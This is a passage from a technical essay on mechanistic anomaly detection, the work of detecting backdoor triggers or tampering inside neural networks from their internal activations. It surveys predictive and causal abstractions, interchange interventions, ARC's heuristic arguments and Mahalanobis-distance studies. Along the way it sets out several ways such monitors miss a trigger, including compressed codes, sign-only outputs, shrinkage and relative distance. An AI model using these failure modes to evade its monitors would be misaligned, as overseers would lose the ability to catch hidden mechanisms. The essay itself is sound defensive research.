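Suppose b = −1 and the trigger sets c to 1. The code is −1, half a standard deviation from its mean, and the output is −1 + 2 = 1, which is equally ordinary. But the abstraction predicts an output of −1, so the consistency error is 2. On nearly all trusted inputs this error is exactly zero, so a value of 2 reveals the trigger.

This works only because the abstraction learned from trusted data. The network computes y from h, so over all possible activations the minimal sufficient statistic for y is y itself. An abstraction trained on enough triggered inputs would also learn the effect of c and correctly predict 1. It would be more accurate but could be a worse detector, because triggered inputs would no longer produce a prediction error.

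The result also depends on observing y precisely. Suppose the monitor receives only the sign of y, as it might with a yes-or-no classifier. If b = 3, the trigger raises the output from 3 to 5, but the predicted and actual signs are both positive, so the consistency error is zero. The trigger changes the sign only when b lies between −2 and 0, which happens for 34% of inputs. The consistency error is zero for the other 66%.

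Those missed cases are central to the task. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) includes low loss in its definition of a mechanistic anomaly. If the target is only the final answer, the consistency error misses such an input whenever the normal mechanism would have produced the same answer.

Predicting a richer target, such as all the activations in the next layer, would help if the trigger affects those activations. However, the code would then have to keep more features, and harmless prediction errors across thousands of activations could mask the trigger's effect, as b masked c in the residual.

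### Theorems about discarded features

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a general version of what happens to a and c. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ alone determines the training target. Any code that is sufficient for the target and minimises the information bottleneck loss contains no information about x₂. Information about x₂ would make the code larger without improving the prediction, so removing it always lowers the loss. A detector that uses only the code therefore cannot find an anomaly confined to x₂.

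One set of experiments tested detectors trained without labels, which learn a substitute task such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. The experiments held out a quarter of the classes in each dataset and used those as anomalies. The datasets contained facial expressions, car models and dishes of food, so the anomalies closely resembled the normal images. A classifier trained with labels, which flagged inputs on which it had low confidence, had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.79. The detectors trained without labels mostly scored between 0.46 and 0.55, close to guessing, although one family of methods reached 0.61 to 0.64 on food. Detectors trained without labels can work well when the anomalies come from an entirely different dataset.

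Training on labels causes a corresponding loss. Every image in a collection of colon tissue slides is a tissue slide, so that fact doesn't help a classifier tell the classes apart. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that an ideally compressed classifier discards such constant features, which removes the evidence that an image comes from a different domain. They compared a classifier fine-tuned on each dataset with a general-purpose image network they left unchanged. The figures are AUROCs averaged over ten datasets.

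| Detector | New classes from the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier, confidence | 0.783 | 0.874 |
| Fine-tuned classifier, Mahalanobis distance | 0.784 | 0.944 |
| General-purpose network, distance to nearby training images | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| General-purpose network first, then distance in the classifier's features | 0.758 | 0.992 |

The general-purpose network was better at recognising foreign images and the classifier at recognising new classes, so neither was enough for both tasks. Using the two in sequence worked nearly as well as using the better one for each task. The classifier's features still retained some information about the domain, because Mahalanobis distance computed from them detected foreign images much more reliably than the classifier's confidence did. The researchers acknowledge that full compression is an idealisation and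 that they did not measure mutual information directly.

Information can also remain in a code but be hard to use. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish this problem from missing information. They trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then treated dogs as anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's features gave an AUROC of 0.537, because the classifier had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

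They then examined four larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Even a linear detector trained on labelled normal and anomalous inputs could not fully separate the harder anomalies. They treated its performance as an estimate of the best possible, though a nonlinear detector might do better. Much of the remaining shortfall came from irrelevant directions. Choosing principal components with the help of the anomalies raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but components chosen for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others.

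*What Information Matters?* (2026), which studies graph data, argues that discarding features unrelated to the label makes a classifier more confident on normal inputs and widens the gap in uncertainty between normal and anomalous ones. This helps a detector that flags uncertain outputs, but not if the anomaly leaves the features related to the label intact and the network's output is confident, as it may be when a trigger is present.

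### Combining the objectives

Reconstruction and prediction discard different features, but training for both does not ensure that c is kept. Balestriero and LeCun analyse the linear case, with a loss equal to the squared error in predicting the target plus λ times the squared error in rebuilding the input. In the made-up network, keeping a reduces this loss by 100λ, keeping b by 4 + 4λ, and keeping c by only 0.01λ. A code with room for one feature keeps b when λ is below 1/24 and a when it is above. A code with room for two keeps a and b. No value of λ makes either code keep c, because c contributes almost nothing to prediction or reconstruction on trusted data.

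Another option is to predict a code instead of an output. In joint-embedding methods, the builder makes two randomly altered copies of each input and trains the encoder to give them similar codes, with a constraint that stops all the codes from becoming identical. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves the linear case exactly. If the alteration adds independent noise of variance s to a feature of variance v, joint embedding ranks the feature by v/(v + s), while reconstruction from the altered copy ranks it by v/√(v + s).

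With equal noise on every feature, both methods rank the features by variance, so c comes last. If the noise instead has variance 300 on a, 1 on b and 0.0001 on c, joint embedding gives scores of 0.25, 0.80 and 0.99, so c ranks first. Reconstruction gives 5, 1.8 and 0.1, so c is still last. Joint embedding can therefore preserve a feature with very little variance, but only if the builder alters the inputs in a way that barely changes that feature, and choosing to protect it would require already knowing a good deal about the anomaly.

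Predictive training can also cause false alarms. Suppose the network had a fourth feature, d, that equals b on every trusted input but has no effect on the output. A code that keeps d predicts y as well as one that keeps b, so the objective does not favour b. Compression does not guarantee that the code keeps b either. *BoRAD* notes that the information bottleneck can preserve a shortcut if the shortcut predicts the target on the training data using the least information. If a later input has b = 0 and d = 3, the network correctly outputs 0, but an abstraction that kept d predicts 3, and the detector flags a normal mechanism. Observing trusted inputs cannot reveal which feature the network uses, but changing b and d separately inside the network can, and causal training relies on such changes.

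## What causal abstractions preserve

A causal objective trains the abstraction on deliberate changes to the network. Changing the code must have the same effect as making the matching change in the network. This extends a simpler requirement about the network's ordinary steps.

### Stepping and abstracting

*Research agenda* treats a computation as a memory state that changes one step at a time. There is a set M of possible states, a function f that carries out a step, and a rule for stopping. For a Turing machine, the state is the tape together with the machine's internal register. For a network, it can be the list of neuron values computed so far, and each step fills in another. An abstraction τ maps each state m to a code, and it needs its own step function F, which turns one code into the next. The two must satisfy

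τ(f(m)) = F(τ(m)) for every state m

This is the consistency condition in symbols. A suitable F exists exactly when any two states that share a code lead to states that also share a code.

In the made-up network, where y = b + 4·max(0, c − 0.5), a code that keeps only b fails this test. The states (b = 1, c = 0) and (b = 1, c = 1) share a code but produce outputs of 1 and 3, and no F can return both.

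The full copy of the state, with τ(m) = m and F = f, and the constant code both satisfy the consistency condition. Their consistency error is zero on every input, triggered or not, so a detector that uses this error as its score does no better than chance. Because the finest and coarsest possible codes both satisfy the condition, it cannot determine how coarse an abstraction should be.

Jenner also requires the abstraction to be minimal, which rules out the full copy, and to predict chosen aspects of the output, which rules out the constant code.

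A third degenerate solution is harder to exclude. Let τ(m) be the computation's final output, which τ computes by running all the remaining steps. The next state leads to the same output, so F leaves the code unchanged and the condition holds. The code predicts the output perfectly, and no coarser code can, because any code that predicts the output also determines this one. *Research agenda* lists this "black box" among its examples of abstractions. The black box contains no information about the mechanism beyond the result, and its consistency error is zero on triggered inputs too. Ruling it out requires limiting how much computation τ may do, for instance by requiring τ to be simple to compute. Jenner acknowledges that much of the difficulty lies in how vague the two demands are.

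### Leaky abstractions

Almost every useful abstraction is leaky, so the two sides of the condition differ on some states. Jenner expects a full theory to need a probability distribution over inputs or states, and an abstract step that returns probabilities for the next code. One commenter on *Research agenda* argued that leaks are the central problem, and that a safety result that requires exact consistency probably leaves out 90% of the work. Jenner agreed that leaks are nearly universal, but thought the exact case was worth studying first because many of its problems also arise in the leaky case.

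Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) developed a theory of approximate abstraction for causal models. It measures the distance between the two results instead of requiring them to be equal, and an abstraction counts as approximate if that distance stays within a chosen limit. Whether an abstraction qualifies then depends heavily on how one combines the distances from different cases. For the code b, the average error on trusted data is negligible, at about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the largest error over all states in which c is between 0 and 1 is 2, as large as the normal standard deviation of the output.

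Keeping c therefore makes the code bigger but barely improves its average accuracy, so a minimal abstraction drops c. Setting a worst-case limit would keep c, but the builder has to decide which states the worst case covers. If it covers every state the network could conceivably be in, the abstraction may have to keep almost everything.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the simpler algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, usually with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

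τ(network's state after intervention i) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention ω(i)

for every allowed intervention i. This is Jenner's condition with interventions in place of ordinary steps.

Their running example is a task from animal psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for the task computes whether the left pair matches, computes whether the right pair matches, and compares the results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers use interchange interventions, which copy activations from one input into another:

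1. Run the network on a base input, such as two squares followed by a square and a circle. Only the left pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input whose right pair matches, and record the activations that supposedly represent "the right pair matches".
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm by setting "the right pair matches" to true. Its answer becomes yes.
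5. Check whether the network's answer is now yes as well.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two answers agree. It gives the abstraction a graded score, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes this kind of graded faithfulness in its general theory.

The variables rarely correspond to separate neurons. On the matching task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that played the roles of the algorithm's variables, but they found the variables after rotating a hidden layer's activation space. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by optimizing a causal objective. It fixes the number of dimensions for each variable, then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's.

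*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all matching interventions even if nothing identifies where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction identifies these locations by assigning each variable its own separate part of the network. A detector needs this stronger property if it is supposed to report which feature went wrong.

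### What swaps reveal about b, c and d

Feature d, the duplicate of b, has no effect on the output. In this example, the base input has b = d = 1 and c = 0.05, and the trusted source input has b = d = −2 and c = −0.1. The table compares the network's output after each swap with the predictions of three abstractions.

| Feature swapped into the base input | Network's output | Code keeps b | Code keeps d | Code keeps b and c |
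|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, from the trusted source | −2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| d, from the trusted source | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| c, from the trusted source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 1, from a triggered source | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The causal objective rules out d, which satisfies the predictive objective as well as b does. A detector trained on the causal objective would not flag a harmless input with b = 0 and d = 3.

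But the code that keeps only b passes every test with trusted sources. Trusted values of c almost never exceed 0.5, and those that do exceed it by only about 0.02 on average, which moves the output by about 0.07. Only the swap from a triggered input shows that c matters, and the builder has no triggered inputs. Many tests would not swap c at all. Distributed alignment search, for example, swaps only the parts of the network it has matched to variables. Checking that the dropped parts are harmless requires swapping them too, as Redwood Research's causal scrubbing does.

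Swaps can produce combinations of values that ordinary observation would miss, although each value comes from a real input. Suppose a trigger fires when two features are both positive, and trusted inputs never have more than one of them positive. A swap between two trusted inputs can then activate it. The causal objective therefore keeps mechanisms that new combinations of trusted values activate, but it can drop mechanisms that need a value no trusted input has.

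A causal abstraction also keeps duplicate features that a predictive one can discard, so it can be finer for the same output. Suppose a network averages two features, b₁ and b₂, that are equal on all trusted inputs. A code with b₁ alone predicts the output perfectly on those inputs. Changing b₁ from 1 to −2 while b₂ stays at 1 makes the output −0.5, but the code predicts −2. The abstraction must keep both features to predict the effect of this change correctly.

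More thorough tests are not always better for a detector. An abstraction that passes the test in the last row of the table has to include the effect of c, so it no longer makes a consistency error on triggered inputs, like a predictive code trained on them. The detector therefore needs to score the code itself, where c = 1 is a highly unusual value. The same applies to the two-feature trigger, which would appear in the code as an unusual combination.

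### Maps that fit any network

This assumes that passing the tests is evidence about the network. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that if a mapping between states is enough for a system to implement a computation, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Requiring interventions to match as well seemed to answer this objection.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it does not if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, with interventions limited to values that inputs can produce:

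- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- Every layer retains all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

This is roughly because an unrestricted map can treat every activation as a separate case. Each layer's activation identifies the input, so the map can assign to that activation the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, the map can translate the new values back into an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

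Their experiments found such maps in practice. On the matching task with a small three-layer network, rotations aligned the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, and the most complex reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. Other experiments tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, even though those models cannot do the task. Rotations came close to perfect alignment only on the fully trained model.

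Sutter and colleagues offer one reply themselves, which is that the theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But the maps they learned were still accurate on held-out swaps, which weakens this reply.

Geiger and colleagues instead make the class of allowed maps part of the definition, so a network implements an algorithm only relative to that class. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the best ways to explore questions of this kind. Most interpretability research allows only rotations or other linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent variables linearly. There is a good deal of evidence for this assumption, but also some counterexamples in small networks.

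*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can make a neuron with no causal role appear to matter, by using a direction halfway between that neuron and one that does matter. The same thing happens with a and b in the made-up network. Suppose a code measures the sum of a and b, the base input has a = 0 and b = 1, and the source has a = 10 and b = 1. Replacing the base's code with the source's raises both features by 5, so b becomes 6 and the output rises from 1 to 6. The inputs differ only in a, which the network ignores, yet the swap makes a appear to control the output.

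An anomaly detector needs an abstraction that works on normal inputs and fails when the mechanism changes. It does not have to find the one true algorithm, so triviality is less damaging to it than to an explanation meant for people. Held-out trusted data can test whether the abstraction keeps working on normal inputs, but not whether it will fail when the mechanism changes, and there is little reason to expect that failure from a map flexible enough to fit any network. Spurious features like the mixture of a and b would also cause false alarms on inputs where only a is unusual.

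Some inaccuracy in the abstraction may even be useful. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the matching algorithm except on one input, where it treats two different objects as the same. Adding this exception to the algorithm would make the abstraction more accurate, but the network's behavior on that input would no longer count as a mistake. The simpler algorithm can be used to identify the error because it wrongly predicts what the network does on that input. The code b is useful to a detector for the same reason.

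### Explaining a regularity

The Alignment Research Center's approach starts from the behaviour to be explained. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the model predicts millions of pixels that consistently show the same diamond from several angles, staying in place over time. Christiano wants an explanation that derives this pattern from the model's weights and the distribution of inputs. A proof is unrealistic for a complex model, so the organisation is trying to formalise a weaker kind of reasoning, called heuristic arguments. A typical step treats two quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they are not.

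The detector then measures how much of the behaviour on a new input this explanation covers. Let f(x) be the quantity of interest and E[f] its average on trusted data. The detector divides the deviation f(x) − E[f] into a part due to the reasons that normally make f vary and a part due to new ones. In the made-up network, the average output is 0 and almost all its normal variation comes from b. On an input with b = −1 and c = 1, the output is 1, so the deviation is also 1, with b contributing −1 and c contributing 2.

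This division is easy when the formula is a sum with two terms. It is much harder when thousands of overlapping mechanisms produce the behaviour, because several sets of reasons may explain the trusted data about equally well.

### Searching all the explanations

One response is to consider every such set. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes searching for an explanation that works on the trusted data but fails on the new input, and flagging the input if the search finds one. The detector then no longer depends on which abstraction training produced. If one candidate keeps b and another keeps b and c, the detector flags the triggered input because the first candidate fails on it.

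Christiano gives a more precise version for the case where the behaviour has N separate possible causes. The builder chooses a small ε, larger than the total share of bad causes, such as tampering, in the trusted data. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour is "plausibly good". For a new input, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of what happened. If that set leaves the behaviour unexplained, the detector treats the behaviour as having a bad cause.

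The drawback is false alarms, which depend on how common the normal causes are. Suppose nine harmless causes each account for 11% of cases, a tenth accounts for 1%, and ε is 2%. The nine common causes cover 99%, so they form a plausibly good set without the tenth. The search then flags every input that works by the tenth cause, which is 1% of normal inputs. If there are instead 100 harmless causes with 1% each, the search can leave out any one of them, so it flags every input. Christiano's example has a billion equally important causes and an ε of one in a billion.

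The method therefore works well only if each normal cause is more common in the trusted data than all the bad causes combined. Better screening of the trusted data allows a smaller ε, but rare, harmless mechanisms will always be the hardest to separate from bad ones.

The search also needs a restricted set of candidates, just as causal abstraction needs restrictions to avoid becoming trivial. If any rule counts as an explanation, one can take a good rule and add an exception for the new input. The modified rule fits the trusted data perfectly but fails on that input, so the detector flags everything. Christiano says the search should resemble picking terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can accept or reject individual cases.

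In the made-up network, the causal objective could prevent a false alarm. Code d fits the trusted data as well as b does, so a search over predictive codes would flag the harmless input with b = 0 and d = 3. If every candidate first had to pass the swap tests, d would be excluded and that false alarm would not occur.

### Harmless but unusual reasons

Swap tests do not help when the network really uses a new mechanism for a good purpose. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the AI now stops a robber with a new defence. The diamond is safe for a reason absent from the trusted cases, so a sensitive detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

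Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. The detector now searches for an explanation that accounts for each sensor's reading on the new input separately, but for as little of their agreement as possible.

With tampering, such an explanation can include the robber's effect on each sensor but leave out that a single robber caused both. The agreement between the sensors then remains unexplained, and the detector raises an alarm. With the clever defence, both readings depend on the diamond's safety. The explanation already had to include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement to account for the trusted data, so the detector raises no alarm. Whether this works for realistic explanations depends on details that the organisation had not settled, and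 it put the idea aside.

### Where the theory stands

In 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to formalising heuristic arguments and another third to using them to detect anomalies. Its later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. The overview says that there is no precise conjecture and that its author cannot describe how the method would work, though some colleagues remain optimistic.

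The Alignment Research Center now focuses on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights rather than from samples of its outputs. Its guiding conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any network architecture, some method of this kind does at least as well on average as sampling. One of its main results is an algorithm for simple feedforward networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The algorithm tracks statistics such as means and variances from layer to layer, and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

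In the made-up network, a sample of 100,000 trusted inputs has about a 97% chance of containing no case where c exceeds 0.5. But someone who reads the formula and knows the distribution of c can calculate how often c exceeds 0.5 and how much that increases the output. An abstraction built from the weights could therefore keep c, even though all the objectives that rely on trusted samples drop it. The organisation's methods cannot yet do this for trained networks. They work best on random weights, and the overview reports that the organisation does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify learned structure and use it in an estimate.

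### Detectors built on abstractions

Causal abstractions are less general than heuristic arguments, but in 2024 Jenner and collaborators considered them practical enough to use for anomaly detection at scale. Jenner's *cupbearer*, a Python library for comparing anomaly detectors on shared tasks, was a natural place to try them. Its documentation mentions several baseline detectors but names none based on abstractions. The list of Jenner's posts up to June 2024 includes the proposals and a comparison of methods for testing explanations, but no results from an abstraction-based detector. As of August 2025, the directory ecosyste.ms listed the last change to *cupbearer*'s code as January 2025.

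In *ejenner's shortform*, Jenner later described becoming too attached to a research idea and not worrying enough when it failed to beat simple baselines. Jenner does not name the idea, so this is not direct evidence against abstractions. Jenner also writes that working on the *cupbearer* library took too much time and favoured experiments that were easy to run with it. Others published results using a modified version of the library. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that detectors based on attribution, which estimates how much each internal component contributes to an output, did not consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

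## Experiments on image networks

Detectors that use only activations are simple enough that researchers can directly vary how much information each one keeps. On image networks, they usually run normal images through a trained network, fit a Gaussian distribution to the activations of one layer, and score new images by their Mahalanobis distance from it. They then drop some of the principal components and measure the AUROC again. The network, the images and the type of score stay the same, so any change in the AUROC comes from the dropped components.

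Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the standard version for classifiers in 2018. Each class has its own mean, all classes share one covariance matrix, and the score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

score = smallest value over the classes of Σ yⱼ²/λⱼ

Here yⱼ is the activation's coordinate along component j, measured from the class mean, and λⱼ is the variance of normal images along that component. Each component adds one term to the sum, so dropping a component removes its term.

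### Keeping only the small components

The idea that the small components matter most goes back at least to Tax and Müller (2003), who studied how to recognise a class with almost no information about anything outside it in *Feature Extraction for One-Class Classification*. They found that the low-variance directions were the most informative for this task, although the common practice was to keep the high-variance ones in the hope that they contained the differences between classes. Normal inputs vary little along the low-variance directions, so dividing by λⱼ makes even a small shift stand out.

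In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The anomalies were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The classifier's final layer of features has 512 dimensions, and the first nine principal components held about 70% of the variance. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939 with all 512 components and 0.941 without the first nine. With only the first nine, its AUROC fell to 0.881, slightly below the 0.893 of ordinary, unscaled distance.

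Classification, unlike detection, depended mostly on the first nine components. A simple classifier trained on those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one trained on all 512. A classifier trained on the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. An abstraction trained to predict the class could therefore drop nearly everything the detector needed.

Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the distance is based on different evidence from a classifier's confidence, and tried combining the two. They tuned detectors on images of house numbers and tested them on a different set of photographs. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUROC was 0.894 for a version of the distance that ignores classes, 0.829 for confidence and 0.964 for both together. The combination helped in most of their tests, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 it reached 0.700, compared with 0.851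 for the distance alone.

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They used EfficientNet-B4, a classifier trained on ImageNet, without further training. The images came from MVTec AD, which covers 15 categories of objects and textures, such as bottles, screws and carpet, and whose anomalies are often subtle defects. At each of the network's nine levels, they averaged the features over the image and fitted a Gaussian to normal examples of one category. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the categories, for level 7, which has 272 features, and for the sum of the distances from the Gaussians at all nine levels.

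| Components kept | Level 7 | Sum of nine levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 0.934 | 0.896 |
| Largest, holding 95% | 0.871 | 0.822 |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Smallest, holding 0.1% | 0.945 | 0.955 |
| Smallest, holding 0.01% | 0.896 | 0.940 |

Dropping the components with the last 1% of the variance lowered the AUROC at all nine levels. At level 7, the smallest components, about 16 on average, hold 0.01% of the variance, yet they detected defects better than the large components that hold 95% of it.

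With the summed score, the smallest components alone also gave a higher AUROC than the full set, 0.956 compared with 0.948. When Rippel and colleagues enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, the figures were 0.958 and 0.952. Most of this second gain came from the grid category, where the AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.897. The average gain in the other fourteen categories was about 0.001. The experiment is good evidence that this detector does not need the large components, but much weaker evidence that dropping them improves it.

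The defects mostly appeared as unusual combinations of features. Scaling each level-7 feature by its own standard deviation and ignoring correlations gave an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.967 for the Mahalanobis distance. The input (3, −3) in the two-neuron example is an anomaly of this type.

Rippel and colleagues also concluded that combinations of features that hardly vary in normal images are difficult to learn from normal images alone. Their network had learned its features from ImageNet's much more varied photographs. An autoencoder they trained only on normal images of each category, using reconstruction error as the anomaly score, reached at most 0.818. An abstraction trained only on trusted activations may have the same difficulty, even when the network's activations contain evidence of an anomaly.

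### When small components add noise

The score divides by variances estimated from a sample of images. When the sample is small, the smallest estimates are too low, because the smallest components are partly the directions in which the sample happened to vary least. New normal images vary more in those directions, and dividing by the low estimates magnifies the difference.

Estimating the covariance from limited training data can greatly increase the distances computed for new normal images. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with 272 features and 544 training images. With the true covariance, normal images would have an average squared distance of 272, with a standard deviation of about 23. With the estimated covariance, the average for new normal images is about 546, so a threshold meant to flag 5% of them would flag almost all.

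Rippel and colleagues ran into this problem when they set thresholds from Gaussian theory. With the smallest EfficientNet, a threshold intended to give 0.3% false alarms gave 99.8%. Enlarging the training set with altered copies helped, but the outcome still depended on the components:

| Components kept (smallest EfficientNet, level 7) | False alarms, 0.3% intended | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 5.8% | 0.903 |
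| All | 13.5% | 0.932 |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 18.9% | 0.937 |

The components that were best at ranking anomalies above normal images also gave the least reliable threshold. The AUROC conceals this cost.

A common remedy is shrinkage, which Rippel and colleagues used throughout. It mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a matrix that gives every direction the average variance:

(1 − ρ) × estimated covariance + ρ × average variance × identity matrix

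A standard formula chooses the weight ρ from the data. Shrinkage raises the small variances, which reduces the influence of the small components without dropping them and can hide an anomaly. In the made-up network, a ρ of just 1% would raise the variance assigned to c from 0.01 to 0.36. The trigger would then add 2.8 to the squared distance instead of 100, while ordinary variation in a and b makes that squared distance fluctuate by about 1.9.

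Even when the variances are known perfectly, components that the anomaly does not affect still add random variation to the score. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found a case where this variation outweighed the evidence of an anomaly. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of different classes, as the anomalies. The anomalies were clearly farther away than normal images only along the 120 largest components. Along the remaining components, which contributed much of the total distance, the averages for the two sets were about the same. The AUROC was 0.750.

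This is the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found. Ren and colleagues note that the earlier work mainly used anomalies very different from the training images. That can't be the whole explanation, because the defects in MVTec AD are subtle and the small components still detected them. The type of difference probably matters more than its size. A new class of object differs in the features that distinguish classes, which vary widely among normal images, whereas a scratch on a bottle changes something that stays nearly constant across normal bottles.

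Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance as a fix. For each class, it takes the squared distance from the class mean and subtracts the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Components along which the classes do not differ add nearly the same amount to both distances, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC rose to 0.811. In a simulation where the anomalies differed from normal data along only one component, it rose from 0.831 to 1.

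This correction could harm mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose the made-up network were part of a classifier and c had the same distribution in every class. The trigger would add 100 to both squared distances, so the subtraction would cancel its effect. The method relies on the assumption that features shared by all classes are background, which would be wrong for c.

Whether the small components help also depends on how the network was trained. With a vision transformer trained on other images, the ordinary distance separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.672, and the relative distance reached 0.799. After further training on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance scored 0.944 and the relative distance 0.931, so using the relative distance no longer helped. Ren and colleagues suggest that the further training had removed the disruptive features.

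### Results on newer networks

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated the component-removal experiment on a range of modern image networks and found that the most useful components differed between networks. The experiment used ImageNet as the normal data and kept either the largest or the smallest K components, for different values of K. Some networks came close to their best performance with a few large components, while others needed most of the spectrum. One vision transformer did best mainly with the small components.

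*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) makes the strongest case for dropping small components. It tests three networks trained to match images with captions, each producing between 512 and 768 features, on four datasets without further training. The detector keeps the largest components that together account for either 95% or 99% of the variance. A simple rule chooses the threshold based on how quickly the variances fall, so choosing it requires no examples of anomalies.

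The compressed distance beat the full one in 22 of 24 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The largest gains were on ImageNet. For the MetaCLIP2 network, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.906 for images very unlike ImageNet's, and from 0.739 to 0.759 for more similar ones. On the other three datasets, no gain was larger than about 0.01.

Rippel and colleagues also tried keeping 99% of the variance, and it made their detector worse. Bolluyt and Comaniciu attribute their gains to unused features. A particular dataset may occupy only part of what a general-purpose network can represent, which leaves some variances close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies noise. Small-sample error is an unlikely cause on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images for estimating at most 768 variances. The two studies also used different networks and different anomalies, which were defects for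 Rippel and colleagues and different kinds of picture for Bolluyt and Comaniciu, and neither study varied these factors separately. Bolluyt and Comaniciu found that including the low-variance components made the total score worse, but they did not test those components alone, so the components may still hold some evidence of anomalies.

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) instead divides each activation vector by its length before fitting the Gaussian. This compression discards a single number, the length, and keeps the direction. Averaged over 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of anomalies, it reduced the share of anomalies missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, with the detector's threshold set to let through 95% of normal images. This was the best average of all the methods compared.

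The length of the activations had been distorting the anomaly scores. If activations in many dimensions followed the fitted Gaussians, their lengths would hardly vary within a class. In the SwinV2-B network, they varied widely within and between classes. Long activations got high scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the image was normal. Very plain synthetic images, such as solid black, tend to produce short activations, so the detector often missed them. On 17 sets of simple synthetic images, the SwinV2 detector failed on 10 before the change and none after.

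The change made detection worse for three of the 44 networks. Two of these were vision transformers trained with a particular recipe, whose activation lengths were already well behaved. For one of them, the share of missed anomalies rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. Using the direction alone also discards information about length, so a mechanism that doubled every activation would go undetected.

Janiak and colleagues made this compression adjustable by dividing each activation by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the activations unchanged, while β = 1 keeps only their direction. The best value varied widely between networks and anomalies, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They therefore chose β for each network from normal images alone, based on how many directions the activations vary in locally and how quickly the variances within each class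 fall. Across twelve networks, the average share of missed anomalies was 37.2% with β = 0, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen values. Trusted data can therefore help somewhat in choosing β, although the gain over a fixed value was small.

### Unusual images and unusual mechanisms

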